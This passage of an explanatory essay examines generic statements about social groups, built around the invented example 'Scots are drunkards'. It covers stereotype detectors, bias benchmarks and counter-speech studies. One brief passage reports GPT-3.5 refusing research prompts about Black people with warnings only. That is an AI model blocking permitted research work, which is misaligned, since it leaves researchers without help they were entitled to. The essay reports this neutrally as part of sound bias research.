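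If adults tend to remember "many Scots" as "Scots", a detector that confuses the two may do little harm when it is used to estimate what readers will come to believe. The mistake does matter for fact-checking, because "many Scots are drunkards" can be true when "Scots are drunkards" is false. GeniL's annotation manual has no example with "many" or "most", so its annotators had to decide such cases for themselves.

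Görge and colleagues combined the signs into one score. For the weights, they used an earlier study in which people had repeatedly compared stereotyped sentences with one another, and chose the weights that best reproduced the resulting ranking. On 483 new sentences, the score differed from the human ranking by 0.07 on average. That sounds accurate, but most sentences lay between 0.3 and 0.7, so even guessing the middle value every time would have produced fairly small errors. Individual sentences show the problem better:

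| Sentence | Human ranking | Score from wording |
|---|---|---|
| Blacks never listen to their parents. | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| All Black people are thugs, you shouldn't trust them. | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Men get hungry when they work hard. | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| … most black kids don't have the best education growing up. | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| African Americans are marginalized in the film industry. | 0.60 | 0.58 |

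The remark about hungry men gets the same score as the one about thugs because they have the same grammatical features. The human ranking also has oddities, such as placing the remark about thugs below the one about children's education, perhaps because people differ in what they count as a strong stereotype. The word "most" makes almost no difference to the score.

### True generics

The sentence about the film industry describes how others treat African Americans, not what African Americans are like. The scheme of Görge and colleagues records this difference, but the sentence still scores slightly higher than one about a group of black men attacking someone, which got 0.56. A filter based on this score would remove the report of discrimination before the sentence about the attack.

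Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, offer a way to avoid this by distinguishing between bringing a social hierarchy to mind and reinforcing it. On their account, saying that gay people may experience discrimination at work brings a hierarchy to mind without reinforcing it. A detector could apply the distinction by checking whether a sentence ascribes a quality to the group's members or describes something that happens to them.

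That question would not help with every true generic. "Scots die from alcohol more often than the English" ascribes a pattern to Scots, compares them unfavourably with another group and gives no explanation, yet official figures have supported it for decades. GeniL's annotators worked from a manual under which a generalisation can be accurate or inaccurate, so their labels give a classifier no basis for distinguishing this sentence from an insult. If someone used the classifier to remove generalisations from training data, it could remove public health reports as well as jokes about Scots.

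Görge and colleagues could not measure how often such false alarms would happen, because they used only sentences that earlier researchers had collected as stereotypes. To do so, they would need ordinary sentences about the same groups, including true and harmless generics such as "Scots elect their own parliament".

### Which reading a detector can recognise

A detector can flag "Scots are drunkards, so hide your whisky" without identifying which reading the writer intends. The advice about whisky sounds like a warning about Scots in general, which suggests the striking reading. If the writer had added "compared with the English", the quasi-unique reading would be more likely. Without either addition, the sentence often doesn't indicate which reading is meant, and none of these datasets has a label for it.

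Corvi and colleagues' definition of stereotyping includes elements of both readings. They treat stereotyping as a speech act, something a person or system does by producing words. It must present members of a group as similar to each other and different from people outside it, and treat the quality they supposedly share as a mark of really belonging to the group. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine", which likens gay men to each other, contrasts them with straight men and suggests that a masculine man is less authentically gay.

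The similarity requirement resembles the striking reading's claim that all members share a disposition. The difference requirement resembles the quasi-unique reading, though it doesn't specify how much more common the quality has to be. Because the definition requires both, a detector based on it could recognise a stereotype but couldn't determine which reading mattered more.

The requirement about belonging has the odd consequence that some striking generics may not count as stereotyping. Corvi and colleagues classify a sentence as demeaning, not as stereotyping, if it contrasts a group with others and disparages it but doesn't treat the quality it attributes to them as a mark of membership. Their examples of demeaning language include sentences that stigmatise a group as dangerous, immoral or diseased. "Muslims are terrorists" might therefore count only as demeaning, since few people who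 say it think that a peaceful Muslim is not a real Muslim. "Scots are drunkards" could go either way, depending on whether the speaker thinks that a real Scot drinks.

Corvi and colleagues also disagree with an earlier dataset, FairPrism, about sentences that describe individuals. FairPrism's annotators treated "Sally is terrible at math" as a weaker case of the stereotype in "Women are terrible at math". Corvi and colleagues object that Sally may just be bad at maths, and that nothing in the sentence connects this with her being a woman. Their rule would prevent many false alarms. But if a model wrote a hundred stories in which the girls were bad at maths and the boys were good at it, a detector that followed the rule would not flag any single sentence.

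### What tests of language models measure

Tests of bias in language models also differ in which reading they most resemble. CrowS-Pairs, released in 2020, contains 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one about a disadvantaged group and the other about an advantaged one. It tests whether a model assigns the shared words a higher probability when the sentence is about the disadvantaged group. Applied to Scots, it would compare the probability of "are drunkards" after "Scots" with its probability after "the English". This comparison between groups resembles the quasi-unique reading, except that a model's word probabilities also reflect jokes, denials and quotations.

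StereoSet, from 2021, keeps the group the same and compares qualities. It would test whether a model gives "drunkards" a higher probability than "teetotallers" after "Scots are". Its results can differ from those of CrowS-Pairs. Suppose a model gives "drunkards" a probability of 0.002 after "Scots are" and 0.001 after "the English are", but gives "teetotallers" 0.003 after "Scots are". A test like CrowS-Pairs would detect a stereotype about Scots, but one like StereoSet would not. The method of finding an implicit quantifier compares neither groups nor qualities, so its result could differ from both.

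Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, separate two further measures, direction and representativeness. They had GPT-3.5 list 50 words that Americans would use to describe each of many groups, and used dictionaries to find the words about warmth or competence. Direction is where those words fall on a scale, for example from unfriendly to friendly. Representativeness is the share of all the listed words that concern that scale. If 20 of the 50 words for Scots were about warmth, 15 friendly and 5 unfriendly, direction would be about 0.5 and representativeness would be 0.4. If only 4 of the 50 words for the English were about warmth, 3 friendly and 1 unfriendly, direction would be the same but representativeness would be 0.08.

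Direction accounted for only about 5% of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 6% for competence. For example, the model's words for engineers and for musicians were about equally positive on competence, but more of the words for engineers were about competence. A test that measured only direction would miss this difference.

Neither direction nor representativeness matches the striking or the quasi-unique reading of a stereotype. Direction scores a single group on a broad scale such as warmth, rather than on a quality such as drunkenness, and researchers must set two groups' scores side by side to make a comparison. Representativeness reflects what a group brings to mind and, unlike representativeness in Bordalo and colleagues' model, involves no comparison between groups. A group could often bring danger to mind without any implication that all its members are disposed to be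 dangerous.

Asking models directly to list stereotypes may also fail in practice for the groups that developers have tried hardest to protect. GPT-3.5 returned only warnings for every term referring to Black people, so Nicolas and Caliskan had to leave that group out.

### Text written by current models

Nobody appears to have published a count from 2025 or 2026 of how often current models write generics about social groups. The web sentences in GeniL are not model output. FairPrism's annotators judged text written by AI systems, but the dataset dates from 2023 and has no label for generics. In a multiple-choice question about research conclusions, ChatGPT-5 preferred plain generics for reporting solid results, which is a reason to expect many generics about groups but doesn't show how many.

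Researchers who try to make such a count will have to correct for their detector's mistakes. If t is the true share of sentences that contain a stereotype, r the detector's recall and f the share of other sentences that it wrongly flags, then

share flagged = r × t + f × (1 − t)

If 0.5% of sentences state or imply a stereotype, and the detector flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it would flag about 1.4% of all sentences, nearly three times the true share. Researchers could calculate the true share if they knew the detector's two rates, but they would have to measure both on text from the model they are testing. A model that often explains why stereotypes are wrong would cause more false alarms than one that writes recipes, so it might look more prejudiced.

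Researchers would also need to look beyond single sentences, because a model can spread the stereotype through the characters in its stories. They could ask for a thousand stories set in pubs, without mentioning nationality, and record where each character comes from and whether they are drunk. They could then compare the share of Scottish characters who are drunk with the share of English characters who are, and also calculate what share of the drunk characters are Scottish.

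## Correcting a stereotype: which reply answers which reading

A developer can delete "Scots are drunkards" from a model's output before anyone sees it. Once the sentence is in a forum thread or on a travel blog, other people may want to answer it, and an editor may want to keep whatever was true in it and rewrite the rest. Both tasks are difficult because the sentence can mean several things, and refuting one of them may leave the others unanswered.

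### Five replies from a template

Allaway and colleagues wrote a program that builds replies from a stereotype's group, relation and quality. Each reply begins by pointing out that the stereotype is a generalisation about the group, then continues in one of five ways.

| Type of reply | Continuation for "Scots are drunkards" |
|---|---|
| Individuals | The following Scots are not drunkards: Ewan McGregor and two others |
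| Subgroups | The following Scots are not drunkards: Scottish babies and two other subgroups |
| Another group | The English can also be drunkards |
| Lots of people | Lots of people can be drunkards |
| Tolerance | All groups of people deserve tolerance |

The first two are direct exceptions, which name members of the group who lack the quality. The next two are broadening statements, which attribute the quality to another group or to people in general. The program uses the group that people see as the oppressor as the other group, such as men when the stereotype is about women. It uses "can also be" instead of "are" because the researchers didn't want to answer one stereotype with another.

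To find direct exceptions, they used GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They gave it a list of five kinds of men, such as male students and businessmen, or of five individual men, such as Barack Obama and Sherlock Holmes. The model then produced a similar list for the group in the stereotype. A second program estimated how likely each exception was to be true and relevant, and the top three went into the reply.

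Some of the lists were badly wrong. To counter the stereotype that Ethiopians are dirty, the program listed Kenyan marathon runners, Michael Jackson and Ryan Reynolds, none of whom are Ethiopian. Reynolds had been one of the five men in the example list. Its list of individuals to counter "Muslims are terrorists" included Malala Yousafzai but also "all Muslims".

A current model would probably avoid these mistakes, but some problems with exceptions would remain. In reply to "women are vain", the program named Taylor Swift, Sarah Palin and Scarlett Johansson, but people can disagree about whether any of them is vain. True exceptions can also be useless or harmful. It is useless to point out that Scottish babies are not drunkards, because no babies are. A reply to "women are sex objects" named businesswomen, female athletes and female film stars, which could suggest that the stereotype is true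 of other women.

### Which replies people chose

Allaway and colleagues tested the replies on 227 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus. They used only posts for which at least two of the three original workers had written exactly the same implied stereotype. The stereotypes covered 25 groups, but more than half were about black people or women.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, played the role of content moderators. They chose the reply they thought would best counteract the stereotype, and then the second best. Some saw only the post, some only the stereotype, and some both. Three workers judged each item in each setting.

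"Lots of people" was the most popular reply, both as first and second choice. The runner-up was tolerance among first choices and "another group" among second choices. Workers chose direct exceptions least. The order of popularity stayed the same when the researchers counted only replies that workers had not marked as incorrect, which suggests that direct exceptions were not unpopular merely because some were false.

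When workers saw the stereotype spelled out, more of them put the reply "lots of people can be drunkards" first, and fewer put the call for tolerance first. This makes sense, because someone who sees only the remark about the drunk landlord from Glasgow may not see the point of the "lots of people" reply, whereas a call for tolerance fits almost any unpleasant post.

Workers also reported whether they agreed with the statement they had read. Those who agreed were even more likely to choose "lots of people", and less likely to choose the replies about exceptions or tolerance. This may be because someone can accept that "lots of people can be drunkards" and still think that Scots are drunkards.

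Allaway and colleagues conclude that broadening is much more effective than naming exceptions, but they measured only which replies people preferred, not whether a reply changed their beliefs. Most of the workers were white, and most were men, so the people insulted by these posts might have chosen differently.

### A second study with a different winner

In *Beyond Denouncing Hate*, Mun, Vianna and colleagues (2023) extended this work with six strategies. They wrote 60 replies themselves, one per strategy for each of ten stereotypes. Every reply began by stating that the post implied an inaccurate stereotype. Adapted to Scots, the rest of each reply might read as follows.

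| Strategy | Reply to "Scots are drunkards" |
|---|---|
| Other qualities | Many Scots are sensible and self-controlled |
| Broadening | Scots have all sorts of habits, just like any other people, so we can't call them all drunkards |
| Counterexamples | A lot of Scots are sober, including Scottish surgeons, pilots and bus drivers |
| External factors | Generations of jokes and films have kept this false idea alive |
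| Another group | Many English people can also be drunkards |
| Denouncing | This is a hurtful generalisation about Scots |

Workers again picked the two replies they found most convincing. Counting both choices, they picked "other qualities" most often, followed by "broadening", "counterexamples" and "external factors". They picked "other qualities" about twice as often as "another group". "Broadening" was the most common first choice and "denouncing" the least common.

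The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, the most common first choice was a reply that widened the subject to people in general, though the version by Mun and colleagues also pointed out that Scots differ from one another, which "Lots of people can be drunkards" does not. A reply naming other qualities could not have been the top choice in the first study because the program had no template for it.

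Counterexamples probably did better in the second study because people had written them. They also began with "a lot of", which, unlike a list of three celebrities, gives some idea of how many members lack the quality. Denouncing may have done worse because it added little when every reply had already called the stereotype inaccurate. "Another group" was up against stronger replies than GPT-3's lists.

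So a reply's popularity depends partly on the alternatives, and neither study supports a general ranking. Preferences also varied with the stereotype. Broadening was popular for "women are shallow", but nobody chose it for the stereotype about feminists.

### What people and models write

Mun and colleagues also looked for the six strategies in real arguments. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a comment changes someone's view, that person or another reader can award it a delta (Δ). The researchers collected 5,191 comments on posts that implied a stereotype and had GPT-4 label the strategies in each comment.

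Broadening appeared in 68.8% of the comments with a delta and 64.1% of those without one. Denouncing appeared in 32.6% of the comments with a delta and 36.1% of those without. A delta is better evidence of changed belief than a worker's preference, but these differences are small. Comments used between three and four strategies on average. Longer comments may contain more strategies and also persuade people for other reasons. GPT-4's labels were only moderately accurate, with F1 scores from 0.46 for denouncing to 0.73 for counterexamples.

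The researchers then asked GPT-4 and Alpaca, a much smaller model, to reply to the same posts.

| Strategy | Human comments with a delta | GPT-4 | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 43.6% | 31.5% | 11.4% |
| Denouncing | 32.6% | 55.6% | 32.3% |

GPT-4 denounced more and gave fewer counterexamples than the people who had changed someone's mind. This may be partly because the models' instructions described the task as helping people respond to harmful posts, which encourages disapproval, while the people on ChangeMyView were trying to win an argument. Both models date from 2023, so newer ones may reply differently.

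One poster argued from personal experience that 98% of gay men prefer casual relationships to a committed one. GPT-4 warned against generalising and said that no data supported the figure. A commenter who earned a delta mentioned two close gay friends, both in long-term relationships, and asked how the poster had met the gay men they knew. The commenter added that many people in a gay bar may be looking for casual sex, but so are many people in other bars. Another commenter, who was gay and had been in a monogamous relationship for 17 years, did not receive a delta.

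Both commenters gave counterexamples, but only the first explained how the writer's experience could be misleading. One pair of comments can't establish that the explanation made the difference. Still, the same question would be worth asking the passenger on the night train, who has met one drunken Scot and may have sat near dozens of sober ones without noticing where they came from.

### What each reply refutes

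A popular reply may not contradict what the speaker meant. The table shows which of four claims each reply, if true, would refute.

| Reply | "All Scots are drunkards" | Striking reading | Quasi-unique reading | "Only Scots are drunkards" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This Scot is not a drunkard | Refuted | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Some English people are drunkards | Stands | Stands | Stands | Refuted |
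| The English are drunkards about as often | Stands | Stands | Refuted | Refuted |
| Scottish drunkards drink for reasons that other Scots don't share | Refuted | Refuted | Stands | Stands |

Allaway and colleagues match direct exceptions with the striking reading and broadening statements with the quasi-unique reading. But a direct exception, such as a sober Scot, refutes only the stronger claim that all Scots are drunkards. It doesn't refute the striking reading, because a sober Scot might still be disposed to drink.

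Similarly, citing "another group" refutes only the claim that no one but Scots is a drunkard. With the invented figures of 6% and 4%, England has over two million drunkards, but the quasi-unique reading could still be true. The program's softened wording, "the English can also be drunkards", is weaker still. Strictly, it means only that English people could be drunkards, although most listeners would take it to mean that some of them are.

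"Lots of people can be drunkards" has the same weakness, but it could still help by suggesting that there was no reason to single out Scots. A listener who agrees may stop using nationality to guess who drinks. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* offers some evidence that distinctiveness matters. In an experiment with invented groups, people accepted generics about distinctive qualities more readily than generics about shared ones, but only for the second group they encountered. In a conversation about "Scots are drunkards", Scots come first and the English come up only in the reply. If order matters in the same way there, the reply may do little to change what people think of Scots.

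Mentioning Scots' other qualities doesn't refute either reading, since many Scots could be sensible and Scots could still be drunkards more often than the English. It may help by giving the listener something else to associate with Scots. If Bordalo and colleagues are right that people overestimate how common a quality is when it comes to mind easily, this could lower an exaggerated estimate of how many Scots are drunkards. It seems less promising when people fear a group, because someone who believes the group is dangerous will not be reassured to hear that many of its members are generous.

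Tolerance doesn't contradict any of the four claims. It can even sound like a concession, because people usually speak of tolerating things they dislike.

### Replies that would work

A reply to the quasi-unique reading has to compare how common drunkenness is in the two groups. If the rates are about equal, the claim is false on that reading. If the rates are 6% and 4%, whoever replies should admit the difference and explain how small it is, because denying it would be dishonest and easy to expose.

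Rhodes and colleagues cite experiments in which generics meant to express equality between boys and girls often reinforced stereotypes instead. "Scots are as sober as the English" could have a similar effect, because it treats the English as the standard. "Drunkenness is about equally common in Scotland and England" gives the same information without making either nation the standard.

The striking reading calls for a reply about causes, such as that the man on the train had just lost his job. In research on such explanations by Nadya Vasilyeva and Tania Lombrozo (2020), cited by Mun and colleagues, people who attributed a group's quality to its circumstances thought of it as more flexible and less essential to belonging to the group.

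But an outside cause doesn't always refute the striking reading. If cheap whisky tempts everyone in Scotland, a sober Scot may be disposed to drink for the same reason as the drunkards. Someone who gives this reply has to add that the cause doesn't affect most Scots. They also concede that there is some heavy drinking to explain, so the reply is a poor choice when the stereotype has no basis. The replies by Mun and colleagues avoid this problem because their external factors explain why people believe the stereotype, not why members of the group behave as they do.

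A speaker can also switch readings during an argument. Wodak and colleagues illustrate this with "Latinos are lazy", an example they take from Langton, Haslanger and Anderson. When someone points to many hard-working Latinos, the speaker can reply that Latinos still tend to be lazy. The speaker can answer evidence against this tendency by saying that most Latinos are lazy anyway.

Wodak and colleagues suggest asking the speaker for a percentage. Someone who calls Scots drunkards and then estimates that one Scot in twenty is a drunkard has withdrawn most of what a listener might have inferred. But this figure doesn't establish whether the claim is true on either reading. For the quasi-unique reading, the speaker would also have to estimate the percentage of English people who are drunkards. For the striking reading, they would have to say why some Scots drink and whether other Scots share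 that reason.

A written reply can cover all of this at once. If the invented figures were real, it could say, "About 94% of Scots are not drunkards. The rate is 6%, compared with 4% in England, and the difference comes from a few towns with high unemployment." This rejects the exaggerated estimate and the shared disposition but accepts a small difference. It is much duller than the stereotype, and people may remember it less well.

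### How people explain exceptions away

Even a true and relevant exception may leave a stereotype unchanged for psychological reasons. Kunda and Oleson (1995), in *Maintaining Stereotypes in the Face of Disconfirmation*, studied people who read about someone who did not fit a stereotype, such as an introverted lawyer. People who knew nothing else about the lawyer were willing to revise their view of lawyers. Those who also learned an irrelevant detail, such as the size of the lawyer's firm, tended not to. They seem to have used the detail to put the lawyer in a special subgroup, which psychologists call subtyping.

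A celebrity is a particularly poor exception because listeners can use the many other things they know about someone like Ewan McGregor to set him apart from ordinary Scots. An unknown Scot would be harder to explain away, but GPT-3's example list led it towards famous names. The program's replies also name subgroups, such as businesswomen and film stars, which listeners can readily use as subtypes.

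Allaway and colleagues say that the unpopularity of direct exceptions fits this research. But Kunda and Oleson studied whether people changed a stereotype after meeting an exception, while the Mechanical Turk workers judged which reply would be best. A worker could reject a list of exceptions simply because it was clumsy.

The research on subtyping also suggests that exceptions are more effective when they cover a large share of the group. A claim such as "most Scots drink moderately or not at all" is hard to explain away as a few special cases. It still doesn't refute either reading, but it does correct a listener who thinks most Scots are drunkards.

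### Corrections that change beliefs

Several studies of children have measured beliefs instead of preferences. *Speaking of Kinds* (Foster-Hanson, Leslie and Rhodes, 2022) tested corrections of generics with 497 children aged four to seven. Some corrections narrowed the generic to one individual. In the second of the paper's two studies, about gender, others broadened it to a wider category.

Narrowing made children less likely to think that group membership explained what members were like. Only broadening made children less likely to endorse gender norms, meaning ideas about what boys and girls should do. Neither correction changed whether children thought the qualities were inherited, and the effects on what they expected of other members were mixed.

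A narrowing reply to the passenger on the train would be "No, *that man* was drunk". It directly challenges the step from one person to all Scots, which is where the striking reading begins in Leslie's account. It is less useful against someone repeating an old joke with no particular Scot in mind. A broadening reply would be "People get drunk", which resembles the "lots of people" template.

The evidence for narrowing includes the earlier experiment in which children essentialised Zarpies less after hearing "No, *this* Zarpie has striped hair" than after hearing a flat denial. *Form Over Content*, a conference summary from 2019, describes a similar test with a real category and an invented quality. Children heard "Girls have flurp hair", followed either by agreement or by "No, this girl has flurp hair". Those who heard the correction had weaker essentialist beliefs about gender than those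 who heard agreement. Because no one objected in the agreement condition, part of the effect may have come from hearing any objection at all.

If a flat denial such as "Scots are not drunkards" works less well, one reason could be that it is also a generic. Wodak and colleagues point out that denying a generic leaves in place the assumption that the group has a distinctive nature. A listener can stop thinking of Scots as drunkards but still think of them as a separate kind of people who must have some other typical fault.

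It is less clear whether people should also avoid generics that contradict a stereotype. After King, Scott and colleagues (2020) showed children videos that went against stereotypes about toys, the children made fewer stereotypical predictions about which toys other children would like. It made little difference whether the message was "boys like dolls" or "this kid likes dolls". In one experiment, the "boys like dolls" version also changed which toys children chose for others.

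By contrast, Benitez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes (2026), in *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, suggest that "That girl is great at soccer!" may work better than "Girls are good at soccer too!" They recorded 192 parents talking about gender with their three- to five-year-old children, and reported the link described earlier between parents' generics and children's essentialism.

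The study by King and colleagues is stronger evidence about what a message causes, because the link between parents' generics and children's beliefs is only a correlation. But it measured predictions about toys rather than beliefs about a group's nature. A child who hears "boys like dolls" might expect more boys to play with dolls but also become surer that boys are a distinct kind of person. For adults, "Scots are moderate drinkers" could likewise improve their estimate of how much Scots drink but encourage them to essentialise Scots. Neither study tested this or involved a frightening quality.

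### Rewriting a sentence

Developers can also have a model revise a stereotype before anyone reads it. Unlike a reply, a revision replaces the original sentence, though it may keep parts of its meaning. These are some possible revisions of "Scots are drunkards", using the invented figures where necessary.

| Change | New sentence | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Add a quantifier | Many Scots are drunkards. | The link between Scots and drunkenness |
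| Add "people who are" | People who are Scottish are drunkards. | The whole generalisation |
| Remove the noun "drunkards" | Scots get drunk a lot. | The generalisation, but no label for a type of person |
| Add an outside cause | Scots drink heavily because so many are out of work. | The generalisation, but not an inborn nature |
| Compare two groups | About 6% of Scots and 4% of English people are drunkards. | The difference between the groups |
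| Describe one case | Our landlord was drunk by noon. | What the writer saw |

Adding "many" is the easiest change for a program to make, but it may make the sentence harder to challenge, since "many Scots are drunkards" is arguably true. In the study by Novoa and colleagues, quantifiers made statements about political parties less polarising but did not make them harmless. "Some" weakens the claim further, though readers may wonder why the writer mentioned Scots at all.

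The "people who are" wording is related to Leslie's 2017 recommendation to use fewer nouns as labels for racial, ethnic and religious groups. Leslie suggested describing someone, where necessary, as "a person who follows Islam" instead of "a Muslim". The longer description presents religion as one fact about a person, while the noun can suggest a separate kind of human being.

This advice works better for individuals than for stereotypes. "A man from Glasgow was drunk" places less emphasis on nationality than "a Scot was drunk", and "a man was drunk" leaves it out. But "people who are Scottish are drunkards" is still a generic and makes the same accusation. The wording's effect on Mistral-7B is not evidence that human readers would find it milder.

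Citing an outside cause changes the explanation that readers are likely to accept, though the experiment on painted hair suggests that it does so more reliably for adults than for young children. However, "Scots drink heavily because so many are out of work" is still a generalisation about Scots. A more accurate version would describe the people the claim concerns, such as "In towns where many people have lost their jobs, more people drink heavily." This sentence no longer links drunkenness with being Scottish, although readers may still make the link if every town in the article is in Scotland.

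A model with no evidence about Scottish drinking may invent causes or figures to make its sentence look respectable, a risk that simpler changes avoid. A false statistic could do more harm than an obvious insult, because readers are more likely to believe it. A model should leave out any comparison or explanation it can't support.

In the travel blog, the only evidence for "Scots are drunkards, so hide your whisky" was one landlord. An honest revision would be "Our second landlord was drunk by noon, so we hid our whisky." The writer would also have to remove "of course" from the sentence about the landlord from Glasgow.

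Applying these changes to every generic about people would be a mistake. Wodak and colleagues reject giving up such generics entirely because some, such as "surgeons wear scrubs", are harmless, and Saul thinks campaigners need others. Adding "some" to every generic would turn "black people face discrimination" into "some black people face discrimination", which would make a widespread injustice sound like a few isolated cases.
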